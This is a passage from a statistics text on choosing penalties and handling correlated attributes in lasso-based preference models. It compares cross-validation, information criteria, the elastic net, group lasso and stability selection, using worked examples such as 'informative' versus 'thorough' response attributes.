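The usual way to choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ is cross-validation. Wu and Wang (2019) describe the $K$-fold version in *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression*, where $K is typically 5 or 10. The analyst divides the data at random into $K$ parts, fits the lasso at each candidate $\lambda$ on all parts but one, and measures the error on the part left out. After leaving out each part once, the analyst averages the errors for each $\lambda$ and chooses the $\lambda$ with the lowest average. Recent methods still use this as the default, including the one in *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection*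 (2026).

Cross-validation is well justified if the goal is prediction. *On Cross-Validated Lasso* (Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov, 2016) proves that the prediction error of the resulting model shrinks at nearly the fastest possible rate as the data grow. But the $\lambda$ that predicts best tends to select some irrelevant attributes. A larger $\lambda$ would keep them out, but it would also shrink the weights of the relevant attributes, which makes predictions worse. An irrelevant attribute with a tiny weight does little harm to predictions, so the $\lambda$ that predicts best is fairly small.

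This happens even without any correlation. In an example with 1,000 pairs and 22 uncorrelated attributes, two attributes have a true weight of 0.3 and the other 20 have no effect. The $\lambda$ with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.034, and the model then selects about five of the 20 irrelevant attributes. Keeping all 20 out in 95% of samples requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.086, which roughly triples the avoidable part of the prediction error. With 15,000 pairs, both values of $\lambda$ are just over a quarter as large, but the model still selects about five irrelevant attributes at the smaller one.

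*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) proves a stronger result for a growing number of variables. In its example, only one variable is relevant and the rest are noise, yet with the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions, the lasso selects the wrong set with a probability that approaches 1. With a larger $\lambda$, it can select the right set.

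### Rules that favour shorter lists

The one-standard-error rule is a common way to get a larger $\lambda$. It takes the largest $\lambda$ whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the minimum, on the grounds that the data cannot clearly distinguish models whose errors are that close. The standard error is the standard deviation of the $K$ fold errors divided by $\sqrt{K}$. The rule comes from 1984 work on regression trees. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule selected models half the size of those with the minimum error.

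*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule. Because the folds share training data, their errors are not independent, and the estimated standard error was sometimes wrong by 50% to 100% in either direction. The rule still usually selected variables more accurately than the minimum-error choice, but it often predicted worse. *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) used the rule to decide which small weights to set to zero after averaging lasso fits from several sites. In the baseline simulation, this raised selection accuracy (the F1 score, where 1 is perfect) from 0.268 to 0.496. But when the true effects were weak, the rule removed every variable in 98% of runs.

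A composite attribute is a further problem for the rule, because raising $\lambda$ moves weight towards the composite. In the three-attribute example, the penalty adds about $2.14\lambda^2$ to the squared error when $\lambda$ is below 0.21, and the standard error of the cross-validated error is about $0.63/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring sampling error in the weights, the rule therefore gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.10 with 1,000 pairs and 0.14 with 250. At 0.14, all three attributes have equal weights. With 100 pairs, $\lambda$ is about 0.17 and the composite, "overall quality", has more than twice the weight of either real attribute. The rule helps exclude irrelevant attributes that fit the data by chance, but not those that act as proxies for relevant attributes.

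Information criteria use the whole dataset and charge a model for each attribute it selects. With $k$ nonzero weights and a maximized likelihood $L$, the two standard ones are

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\log L+2k,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+k\log n,$$

and lower values are better. Counting nonzero weights is reasonable for a lasso, since *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics* (2024) notes that their number is an unbiased estimate of its degrees of freedom. With 1,000 pairs, BIC charges 6.9 per attribute and AIC only 2, so BIC gives shorter lists. Wu and Wang report that AIC-type criteria suit prediction, while BIC-type criteria can identify the true model in large samples. They also describe an extended BIC for problems with many candidates, which adds a charge for the number of possible sets of the same size.

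BIC can only identify the true model if that model is among the candidates. Wu and Wang warn that the lasso path may not contain it, and in the three-attribute example about half of all paths do not. Zhao and Yu mention a remedy from other researchers, which is to use the lasso for a first cut and then compare every subset of the attributes it selects. At $\lambda=0.10$, the first cut leaves "accurate", "clear" and "overall quality", so only seven nonempty subsets need refitting without a penalty. With 1,000 pairs, the model with "accurate" and "clear" has a BIC about 53 points lower on average than the model with "overall quality" alone. Adding "overall quality" to the pair would lower BIC in fewer than 1% of samples.

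### Choosing λ for a readable list

Some analysts may raise $\lambda$ until the list of selected attributes is short enough to read. Choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation is justified for prediction, and choosing it by BIC is justified for selection under certain conditions, but neither justification covers choosing it for readability. A list shortened to six attributes this way may be a convenient summary, but it is not evidence that people attend to six attributes, because the analyst chose the length.

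The number of attributes an analyst wants can also determine which ones are selected. In the three-attribute example, an analyst who wanted one attribute would get "overall quality". An analyst who wanted two would usually get "overall quality" and whichever of "accurate" and "clear" had the larger label covariance in the sample. The correct list has two attributes, but an analyst who lowered $\lambda$ until two appeared would almost never find it.

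It is better to report the whole path, with marks at the $\lambda$ that minimizes cross-validated error and the one that the one-standard-error rule gives. This costs almost nothing to compute. For a few dozen attributes, a plot is readable, and a table can list where each attribute enters or leaves and whether its weight changes sign. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds over a wide range of $\lambda$ or only near the value that the analyst chose. (Stability selection also looks across a range of $\lambda$, but combines it with resampling.)

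A weight that rises early and then falls as other attributes enter, like the one on "overall quality", suggests that the attribute was standing in for them. When there are many more pairs than attributes, the plot should extend to $\lambda=0$, the only point where the penalty does not favour composites, although sampling error is larger there. "Overall quality" has a variance inflation factor of 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6, so the standard error of its unpenalized weight is about 1.9 times what it would be without the correlations. With 1,000 pairs, that standard error is roughly 0.05, small enough to distinguish a true weight of 0.3 from zero.

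## The elastic net and other ways to keep correlated attributes together

When the model selects "informative" but not "thorough", an analyst cannot tell from the selected set that "thorough" would have predicted people's choices nearly as well. One remedy is to change the penalty so that correlated attributes enter the model together. Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to do this, with gene studies in mind. Genes on the same biological pathway often have correlated activity, and a researcher who finds one of them usually wants to find the rest.

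### How the elastic net shares weight

The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty. With squared error, its weights minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_j d_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the squared penalty. Setting $\lambda_2=0$ gives the lasso, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives ridge regression. With both above zero, the elastic net shares weight as ridge does but can still drop attributes.

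For two attributes with positive weights, the optimality conditions are

$$c_1-w_1-\rho w_2=\lambda+\lambda_2w_1,\qquad c_2-\rho w_1-w_2=\lambda+\lambda_2w_2.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $\lambda$, and adding them gives the total weight:

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho+\lambda_2},\qquad w_1+w_2=\frac{c_1+c_2-2\lambda}{1+\rho+\lambda_2}.$$

In the running example, the label covariances are 0.50 for "informative" and 0.48 for "thorough", and the correlation between the two attributes is 0.95. With $\lambda=0.20$ and $\lambda_2=0.5$, the difference between the weights is 0.02/0.55 ≈ 0.036 and their sum is 0.58/2.45 ≈ 0.237. "Informative" gets 0.137 and "thorough" gets 0.100, where the lasso gave them 0.30 and 0. The difference between the weights is the gap in label covariance multiplied by a factor, which the squared penalty reduces from 20 to about 1.8.

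The elastic net also makes the selected set more stable. At these settings, it leaves out "thorough" only if the gap in label covariance exceeds about 0.11, compared with 0.015 for the lasso. With 250 pairs, the gap has a standard error of 0.02, so the elastic net selects both attributes in practically every sample. The lasso selected both in only 55% of samples of that size when the true gap was zero.

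If the model contains other attributes, the formula for the difference still holds once we replace $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the covariances that remain after accounting for them. Zou and Hastie also proved a bound that does not require knowing those covariances. For standardized attributes, labels of +1 and −1, and two weights with the same sign, their argument gives

$$|w_j-w_k|\le\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho_{jk})}}{\lambda_2}.$$

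The proof subtracts the two optimality conditions, which shows that $\lambda_2(w_j-w_k)$ is the covariance between the residual and $d_{ij}-d_{ik}$. The mean square of $d_{ij}-d_{ik}$ is $2(1-\rho_{jk})$, and the mean square of the residual cannot exceed 1, because otherwise setting all weights to zero would give a lower objective. *On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) proves that the same bound holds for weights with opposite signs. The bound guarantees equal weights for identical attributes, but it can be very loose otherwise. In the running example it is 0.63, about 17 times the actual difference between the weights.

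### Undoing part of the shrinkage

Both penalties shrink the weights, and Zou and Hastie found that this double shrinkage often made predictions worse. They called the minimizer of the objective the naive elastic net and multiplied its weights by $1+\lambda_2$ to get their final estimate. In the running example, this raises the weights to 0.205 and 0.150 without changing which attributes are selected.

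The rescaled weights are what the lasso would give if every correlation $\rho$ were $\rho/(1+\lambda_2)$. The correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.63, and the entry rule gives the same selection as before, but "thorough" enters when $\lambda$ falls below 0.45 instead of 0.10. As $\lambda_2$ grows, the correlation used in the fit approaches zero. In the limit, each attribute's weight depends only on its own label covariance, which gives 0.30 for "informative" and 0.28 for "thorough".

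The factor $1+\lambda_2$ is derived for squared-error loss, so it is only a rough correction for a logistic preference model. The glmnet package minimizes the objective without rescaling the weights, so they correspond to the naive elastic net.

### When only one attribute matters

Suppose people care about informativeness but not thoroughness, with true weights of 0.5 and 0. Preferred responses are still more thorough on average, because the two attributes are correlated. The label covariances are 0.50 and 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. With the same penalties as before, the elastic net gives "informative" a weight of 0.140 and "thorough" a weight of 0.095, while the lasso correctly keeps only "informative".

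The table compares three sets of true weights with the same total. It assumes unlimited data, $\lambda=0.20$ for both methods and $\lambda_2=0.5$ for the elastic net, without rescaling. The first number in each cell is for "informative" and the second for "thorough".

| True weights | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0 | 0.30 and 0 | 0.140 and 0.095 |
| 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.295 and 0 | 0.131 and 0.104 |
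| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.147 and 0.147 | 0.117 and 0.117 |

The lasso drops "thorough" in the middle row even though people value it. The elastic net keeps both attributes in every row, including the one where thoroughness has no effect. It shrinks the total weight to about half its true value and the difference between the weights to one eleventh of its true value. If both true weights are zero or more and sum to 0.5, the elastic net gives "informative" between 40% and 60% of the total, however the true weight is split between the two attributes.

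Sharing weight is therefore an assumption built into the penalty, so a shared weight is not evidence that both attributes matter. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* (2025) similarly notes that the elastic net groups chemical pollutants because people are exposed to them together, not because they have similar health effects.

The squared penalty also makes the problem with composite attributes worse. In the earlier example, adding $\lambda_2=0.5$ at $\lambda=0.10$ lowers the weights on "accurate" and "clear" from 0.16 to 0.094 each. It also raises the weight on "overall quality", which has no effect of its own, from 0.07 to 0.098, making it the largest of the three.

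### Simulations that suit the elastic net

Zou and Hastie's simulations favour the elastic net partly because of their design. In one, 15 of the 40 variables are relevant. These form three groups of five, with correlations of about 0.99 within each group, and all 15 have the same true weight. The elastic net selected a median of 16 variables and the lasso 11, and the elastic net's prediction error was 27% lower than the lasso's. The elastic net's penalty favours similar weights for highly correlated variables, which suits this simulation because the true weights within each group are equal.

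*Difference-of-Convex Elastic Net for Compressed Sensing* (2025) reports a similar simulation with 20 observations and 100 variables. Three of the variables were relevant and had pairwise correlations of 0.99. The lasso found 29.3% of the relevant variables on average, slightly less than one of the three. The elastic net found 76.0%, but it also selected an average of 8.65 of the 97 irrelevant variables.

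The trade-off is much the same in logistic regression. In *A simulation-based comparison of Boruta, LASSO, and Elastic Net for variable selection*, Arabi Belaghi, Yurekli and colleagues (2026) simulated 36 scenarios 1,000 times each, most with only 50 observations. The elastic net found more of the relevant predictors than the lasso but had the highest false-positive rates of the three methods. Its high detection rate may partly reflect the simulation design. Predictors closer together in the list were more strongly correlated, and the relevant ones all came first, so the predictors most correlated with a relevant one were mostly relevant too.

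Boruta, the remaining method in that comparison, uses random forests and keeps a predictor if it is more useful than shuffled copies of the predictors. It found most of the relevant predictors with few false positives when neighbours had a correlation of 0.95, but missed many more at 0.40.

### Choosing the mixing parameter

The guide to glmnet describes the elastic net in terms of a total penalty strength $\Lambda$ and a mixing parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

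$$\Lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_jw_j^2\Big].$$

This makes $\lambda=\alpha\Lambda$ and $\lambda_2=(1-\alpha)\Lambda$. The running example has $\Lambda=0.7$ and $\alpha\approx0.29$. A logistic model needs $\Lambda\approx0.225$ and $\alpha\approx0.44$ for roughly the same effect, because its loss has a different curvature. Lowering $\Lambda$ with $\alpha$ fixed weakens the squared penalty along with the L1 penalty, so correlated attributes share weight less evenly.

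According to the guide, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 tends to select or leave out a whole group of correlated predictors together. A value just below 1 behaves much like the lasso but removes the erratic results that extreme correlations cause. For example, two identical attributes would get equal weights instead of weights that depend on the order of the columns.

Analysts can also choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, together with $\Lambda$. Using the same random split of the data for every candidate $\alpha$ ensures that differences in error do not come from the splits. Zou and Hastie search over $\lambda_2$ instead, typically trying six values from 0 to 100 and choosing $\lambda$ separately for each.

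Cross-validation can select extreme values of $\lambda_2$. On Zou and Hastie's data from 97 men with prostate cancer, it selected $\lambda_2=1000$, at which the rescaled elastic net practically ignores the correlations between predictors. The elastic net's test error was 24% below the lasso's, but the test set had only 30 men and the difference was within the margin of error.

Predictive accuracy is also a poor guide to whether weight should be shared. Suppose people care only about informativeness and the attribute differences follow a joint normal distribution. The lasso and elastic net models then favour different responses in only about 4% of pairs, and the elastic net's accuracy is lower by less than 0.2 percentage points. That difference would reach two standard errors only with about 60,000 held-out pairs. Cross-validation on squared error or log-likelihood is more sensitive, but those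 measures also depend on how much each method shrinks the total weight. Candia and Tsang (2019), in *eNetXplorer*, describe choosing $\alpha$ objectively as a continuing practical challenge. An analyst who wants to interpret the weights should probably report them at several values of $\alpha$.

### Merging correlated attributes

Another option is to merge correlated attributes before fitting. The analyst averages the standardized differences for "informative" and "thorough", rescales the average to variance 1, and fits the lasso with the result in place of the two attributes. In the running example, the merged attribute has a label covariance of 0.496 and a weight of 0.296 at $\lambda=0.20$, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.150 on each original attribute. Averaging makes the two weights equal, whereas the elastic net only pulls them towards each other.

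Averaging two attributes works well when they measure the same quality equally well, because some of their scoring errors cancel. If each has a correlation of 0.975 with usefulness and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.987. But if "informative" has a correlation of 0.995 and "thorough" has 0.955, the average still has a correlation of 0.987, which is worse than using "informative" alone.

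The merged attribute also needs a name. Calling it "informative" would repeat the lasso's problem by hiding that "thorough" contributed half the score. "Informative and thorough, averaged" is clumsy but accurate. A broader name such as "useful detail" implies that both attributes measure a single underlying quality, and that this quality is useful detail. An analyst can partly test this by having a judge score responses for useful detail and checking whether the scores closely match the average. Even a close match would not show that people choose responses for their useful detail.

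Another approach replaces correlated attributes with uncorrelated combinations of them. Nouraie and colleagues note that the results of an earlier method of this kind are harder to interpret because it selects these surrogates instead of the original variables. For example, "thoroughness beyond what informativeness predicts" is well defined, but few readers would find it intuitive.

### Dropping attributes above a cut-off

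Before fitting, many researchers keep one attribute from each correlated group and drop the rest. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) did this with 327 linguistic features in *Who and What?*, a study of how people rate harmful language. They kept every feature whose correlation with all the others was below 0.5 and grouped the rest into clusters. From each cluster, they picked a feature that was common in the literature or easy to interpret.

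Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a higher cut-off in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They used a language model to score people's behaviour in economic games on features such as how sharply a person stops contributing after others behave badly. They then linked features with a rank correlation of at least 0.70 in absolute value and treated those in the same group as near-substitutes. When searching for useful combinations, they considered only one feature from each group.

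Because these rules don't use the outcome, chance patterns in people's choices cannot affect which attribute represents a group. But this also means that the selection isn't evidence about what people value. If an analyst keeps "thorough" because it is easier to explain, a positive weight on it supports a claim about the group, not about thoroughness in particular, so reports should list the attributes that each representative replaced.

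An analyst who uses a cut-off assumes that the dropped attributes add nothing important, which can be badly wrong for composites. Maurer and colleagues used single-linkage clustering, which joins two clusters if any member of one is similar enough to any member of the other. With a cut-off of 0.5, this would put "accurate", "clear" and "overall quality" in one cluster, even though "accurate" and "clear" are uncorrelated. An analyst who kept only "overall quality" would drop both of the attributes that people respond to. Maurer and colleagues inspected their clusters, which could catch a case like this. With a cut-off of 0.7, all three attributes would stay in the model. The composite of six independent skills has a correlation of 0.41 with each skill, so it would stay in the model alongside them with either cut-off.

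### The group lasso

The group lasso keeps the original attributes but selects or drops them in groups that the analyst defines in advance. For a group $g$ with $p_g$ attributes, the usual penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_g\sqrt{p_g}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j\in g}w_j^2}.$$

The penalty on a group is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It has a sharp point where all of those weights are zero, so the whole group can drop out of the model. If the group stays in, the penalty is smooth in each weight and acts like ridge regression within the group, so every member generally gets a nonzero weight.

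If "informative" and "thorough" form a group in the running example, their weights at $\lambda=0.20$ are about 0.156 and 0.142. If people care only about informativeness, the weights are 0.156 and 0.139, so they depend even less on what people actually care about than the elastic net's weights do. A nonzero weight on "thorough" shows only that the group was useful for prediction.

The group lasso is therefore most appropriate when the analyst wants to draw conclusions about groups and has a reason for the grouping other than the correlations. For example, an analyst might group "informative" and "thorough" because their definitions overlap. A variant called the sparse group lasso can also set individual weights within a group to zero, but it still requires groups defined in advance.

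### The Stable Lasso

Nouraie and colleagues distinguish methods that keep correlated variables together from methods that keep only some of them. Their Stable Lasso belongs with the methods that keep only some, and it aims to make the same choice each time. It works as follows:

1. Rank all attributes by how well they predict the outcome, using Air-HOLP, a ranking method related to ridge regression that takes the correlations between attributes into account.
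2. Give the attribute with rank $r$ a penalty factor of $1-1/r$. The factor is 0 for the first attribute, 0.5 for the second, 0.67 for the third and 0.9 for the tenth.
3. Fit a lasso in which each attribute's penalty is $\lambda$ times its factor.
4. Refit on 100 random halves of the data with the same factors, and choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which the stability index of Nogueira and colleagues reaches 0.75. If none does, choose the smallest $\lambda$ whose index is within one standard deviation of the highest.

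In the running example, the ranking decides which attribute gets a nonzero weight. At $\lambda=0.20$, if "informative" ranks first and "thorough" second, their weights are 0.50 and 0. If the ranks are reversed, "thorough" gets 0.48 and "informative" gets 0, even though "informative" has the larger label covariance.

Nouraie and colleagues tested the Stable Lasso on 100 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations and 1,000 variables. The variables formed five groups with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, and each group contained exactly one relevant variable. In the main comparison, the Stable Lasso had a median stability of 0.75 and selected variables more accurately than the other methods, while the ordinary lasso had the lowest median stability. The Stable Lasso also outperformed the sparse group lasso, even though the latter was given the true groups. This design suits a method that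 picks one variable per group, whereas Zou and Hastie's suited a method that keeps every variable in a group.

The improvement on real data was larger. With measurements of 22,575 genes in 60 mice, the highest stability was 0.054 for the lasso and 0.85 for the Stable Lasso. The Stable Lasso selected two genes, one in every refit and the other in 88% of them, and earlier studies had identified both.

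However, these stability figures are hard to compare with the lasso's. Nouraie and colleagues computed the ranking once, on the full dataset, and used it in every refit, so the refits don't show whether a new sample would change the ranking. The top-ranked attribute also has no penalty, so it gets a nonzero weight in essentially every refit, even if it is irrelevant. If each refit selected that attribute and one other chosen at random from thousands, the stability index would still be about 0.5.

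Nouraie and colleagues warn that poorly chosen penalty factors can stabilize the selection of irrelevant variables. For example, a version of the adaptive lasso, which sets its penalty factors from an initial lasso fit, had the highest stability in their main simulation but very poor accuracy. A fairer test for a preference model would repeat the ranking in every refit.

### The Accept-Reject Lasso

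Liu and Zhang try to work out which correlated attributes are really interchangeable. Two attributes can be correlated across a dataset only because it mixes different kinds of pairs. Suppose half the pairs compare a strong language model with a weak one, and the strong model's responses are both more accurate and more polite. "Accurate" and "polite" will then be correlated overall, even if they are uncorrelated when two equally strong models compete. The Accept-Reject Lasso looks for such cases in six steps:

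1. Fit a lasso to the whole dataset.
2. Link attributes whose correlation exceeds a threshold, usually 0.8 in absolute value, and treat each connected set as a problem group.
3. For each problem group, check whether its attributes divide the observations into well-separated clusters.
4. Divide the data into clusters using the attributes from the groups that pass this check.
5. Fit a lasso to each cluster separately, using only the attributes from step 1 and the problem groups.
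6. If the lasso selects two or more attributes from the same problem group together in enough clusters, add them to the original selection.

The reasoning is that a lasso tends to select only one of two interchangeable attributes in every cluster, but may select both if their correlation disappears within clusters. But clustering can also weaken a genuine correlation, because the pairs within a cluster cover a smaller range of scores. For example, if two attributes are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, dividing the pairs into four clusters along their shared direction lowers the correlation within clusters to about 0.64. The method could then add attributes that are interchangeable.

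In Liu and Zhang's main simulation, 300 of 1,000 features are relevant. With 1,000 observations and moderate noise, the Accept-Reject Lasso raised recall, the share of correct features that the model selects, from 26% to 52%. Precision, the share of selected features that are correct, fell from 58% to 48%. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 0.354 to 0.495. The elastic net had 98% recall but only 21% precision, because it selected about 960 of the 1,000 features.

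Liu and Zhang count it as an error to select more than one feature from a group of truly correlated ones, although every feature in the group has a nonzero effect in their simulation. This scoring rule is reasonable for someone who wants a compact model, but it would penalize correct selections if the goal were to find everything that influences people's choices.

The gains on real data are small. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the method added five features to the lasso's 54 and lowered the normalized prediction error from 0.3575 to 0.3571. On a breast cancer dataset, adding it to an adaptive lasso raised accuracy from 97.1% to 98.3%, a difference of two patients in a test set of about 171.

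## Stability selection and the splitting of votes

Unlike the elastic net and the group lasso, stability selection keeps the lasso's penalty. It refits the model on many random halves of the data and reports only the attributes that most of the refits select. This limits the number of irrelevant attributes selected by chance. But the refits divide their selections between near-duplicates such as "informative" and "thorough", so neither may be selected often enough to be reported.

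### The algorithm

The method comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability selection*. For a preference model, it works as follows:

1. Choose a range of penalty strengths $\lambda$ and a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.
2. Draw a random half of the pairs without replacement.
3. Fit the lasso to that half at each $\lambda$ in the range and record the selected sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
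5. For each attribute and each $\lambda$, compute the selection frequency.
6. Keep every attribute whose highest selection frequency over the range is at least $\pi$.

The range can also be a single value of $\lambda$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that, with more pairs than attributes, 100 half-samples take about 5.5 times as much computing as 10-fold cross-validation, which is practical for a few dozen attributes.

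Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict how much vitamin B2 it produces. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could have a real relationship with production. The lasso model chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes. Three of the six unshuffled genes stood out from the shuffled ones on the regularization path, and at least four did on a plot of selection frequencies.

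Ahmed and Richardson reanalysed this example in the discussion published with the paper. Testing each gene separately also picked out five of the six. But in a regression on the six genes alone, only one had a p-value below 0.05. Some of the genes may therefore have stood out because they are correlated with the others. A high selection frequency does not show that an attribute adds information beyond the other selected attributes.

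### The bound on false selections

The main attraction of stability selection is a bound on the expected number of mistakes:

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of irrelevant attributes (those with a true weight of zero) that the method keeps, $p$ is the number of candidate attributes, and $\pi$ is the threshold, which must be above one half. The average number of attributes selected on a half-sample is $q$, counting every attribute that enters at any $\lambda$ in the range.

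The bound assumes that the pairs are independent. It also assumes that the irrelevant attributes are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change their selection probabilities, so each is equally likely to be selected. Finally, it assumes that the lasso is at least as good as random guessing at picking relevant attributes.

Suppose there are 24 attributes, as in Sharma and colleagues' list, the lasso selects three per half-sample, and the threshold is 0.9. The bound is then $9/(0.8\times24)\approx0.47$, or about one false selection in every two datasets. This is less reassuring than it looks because the selection frequencies at a single $\lambda$ sum to three, so at most three attributes can reach 0.9.

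The bound works better with thousands of candidates. With a threshold of 0.9, keeping the bound at 1 allows $q$ to be as large as $\sqrt{0.8p}$, which is 57 for the 4,088 genes but only about four for 24 attributes. Keeping the bound at 0.05 with 24 attributes would require the lasso to select less than one attribute per half-sample on average. In the same discussion, Yen and Yen report reaching this limit with the ten variables of the diabetes study. Over a wide range of $\lambda$, the lasso selected an average of 4.57 variables per half-sample, and keeping the bound at 2 would have required a threshold of 1.022, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

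### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed how the analyst draws the half-samples. Their version splits the data at random into two halves that do not overlap, fits the lasso to both, and repeats this 50 times, for 100 fits in total. The change also makes it easy to see where the bound comes from:

1. If an attribute has a selection frequency of at least 0.9, at most 10 of the 100 fits omit it. In at least 40 of the 50 splits, both halves must therefore select it.
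2. The two halves contain different pairs, so they are independent. If one half selects the attribute with probability $s$, both do so with probability $s^2$.
3. By Markov's inequality, a share that averages $s^2$ reaches 0.8 with probability at most $s^2/0.8$.

For an irrelevant attribute with an average chance of selection, $s=3/24=0.125$ and the limit is about 2%. Multiplying this limit by the 24 attributes gives 0.47 again. The argument depends on each subsample being half the data, since two larger subsamples would have to overlap. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes that other sizes would need a different bound.

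Shah and Samworth do not assume exchangeability or better-than-random selection, but they bound a different quantity, the number of attributes kept despite a low probability of selection in a half-sample, such as $q/p$ or less. They tighten this bound under the mild condition that, for each of these attributes, the share of splits in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution. In the example with 24 attributes, this lowers the bound from 0.47 to 0.16.

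Neither bound protects against an attribute that the lasso selects reliably for the wrong reason. For example, the composite "overall quality" nearly always enters the model before "accurate" and "clear". Selecting it is not an error under Shah and Samworth's definition, because its selection probability is high. It is an error under the original definition, but "overall quality" is far more likely to enter than other irrelevant attributes, which violates the original bound's exchangeability assumption.

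For such cases, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose the randomized lasso, which raises the penalty on some randomly chosen variables in each refit. They prove that this method, with a high selection threshold, can exclude irrelevant variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided that no small group of variables is too close to redundant. In the gene example, all six real genes stood out under the randomized lasso.

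The composite example shows why this helps. Suppose $\lambda=0.05$, the data are unlimited, and each attribute's penalty doubles with probability one half. "Accurate" and "clear" enter every refit, but the selection frequency of "overall quality" falls from 100% to 62.5% because it usually loses its advantage over its parts when its own penalty doubles.

The same randomness lowers the selection frequencies of near-duplicates. Suppose "informative" and "thorough" each have a label covariance of 0.49 and their correlation is 0.95. At these settings, the lasso drops one whenever it has a higher penalty than the other. Each therefore has a selection frequency of 0.75, and both miss a threshold of 0.9 however much data there is.

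### How votes split

Ordinary stability selection has a similar problem, usually called vote splitting. If two attributes predict choices equally well and each refit selects exactly one of them, each attribute is selected in 50% of refits on average. Kent pointed this out in the published discussion and warned that an analyst might conclude that neither attribute is needed.

Vote splitting is milder when some refits select both attributes. Suppose there are 500 pairs, giving half-samples of 250, and the two attributes have the same true label covariance, about 0.49, and a correlation of 0.95. At $\lambda=0.20$, the lasso selects each of them in about 77% of half-samples on average. If "polite" has a label covariance of only 0.30 and is uncorrelated with both, the lasso selects it in about 95% on average. The weaker attribute is more likely to pass a threshold of 0.9 because it doesn't split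 votes with a correlated attribute. All three would usually pass a threshold of 0.6, but lowering the threshold that far would quadruple the error bound.

Faletto and Bien prove a version of this for the case where two equally good proxies for a hidden variable compete with a weaker variable. Each refit selects the first two variables to enter the model. As the sample grows, the expected selection frequency approaches 1 for the weaker variable and 1/2 for each proxy. Stability selection therefore tends to rank the weaker variable above both proxies, even though either proxy alone would predict the outcome better.

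They also simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 200 observations of 100 features:

- Ten features were proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden variable whose coefficient was 1.5.
- Ten were weak signals, independent of the rest, with coefficients falling from 1 to about 0.32.
- Eighty were noise.

Each proxy predicted the outcome better than any weak signal did, since its covariance with the outcome was $1.5\times0.9=1.35$, compared with 1 for the strongest weak signal. Yet stability selection tended to rank the weak signals first, in order of their coefficients, and to leave the proxies out. For most model sizes, its models predicted worse than lasso models with the same number of features.

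Stability selection still had the highest stability index at most model sizes because it kept leaving out the proxies. The other methods usually included a proxy, but not always the same one, which lowered their index. An analyst who judged the methods by stability alone would have preferred stability selection, even though it consistently missed the strongest influence on the outcome.

### Half-samples share the luck of the full sample

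An average selection frequency of 50% describes what happens over many datasets. In a single dataset, the frequency can be far from 50% even when two attributes are truly tied.

Let $G$ be the gap between the label covariances of "informative" and "thorough" in the full dataset. By the sampling formula, its standard error is $s=\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}$. Every half-sample comes from this dataset, so the gaps in the half-samples vary around $G$ and not around the true gap. A separate sample of $n/2$ pairs would have a variance of $2s^2$. Drawing half of a fixed dataset without replacement cuts that in half, to $s^2$. If each refit selects only the attribute with the larger label covariance, then

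$$\text{selection frequency of "informative"}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{G}{s}\right).$$

When the true gap is zero, $G/s$ is standard normal, so $\Phi(G/s)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. "Informative" therefore has a frequency above 0.9 in a tenth of datasets, and "thorough" does in another tenth. In a fifth of datasets, then, one of two equally good attributes passes the threshold and looks like a clear winner.

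Collecting more pairs does not change this share, and neither does drawing more half-samples, which only measures $\Phi(G/s)$ more precisely. A selection frequency of 0.9 means that the gap in the full sample is 1.28 standard errors above zero. Researchers usually require 1.96 before calling a difference significant.

One-sided results are even more common when refits can select both attributes. With 500 pairs, $\lambda=0.20$ and a true tie, exactly one of the two attributes reaches a selection frequency of 0.9 in about 82% of datasets. If $G$ favours "informative" by one standard error, the frequencies are about 0.98 for "informative" and 0.52 for "thorough".

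Kirk, Lewin and Stumpf found the same pattern by simulation, in another contribution to the published discussion. They generated 1,000 datasets in which two relevant variables had equal effects and a correlation of 0.8. In some datasets, stability selection reliably chose the first variable and not the second, and in others it did the reverse. In the rest, both variables had lower selection frequencies and might have missed the threshold.

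### Counting a selection of any member

A simple remedy for vote splitting is to count how often the lasso selects at least one attribute from a group. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention this possibility, and Kirk and colleagues recommend it and also suggest running stability selection with the elastic net. In the tied example, the lasso selects "informative", "thorough" or both in practically every half-sample, so the group's selection frequency is about 100%.

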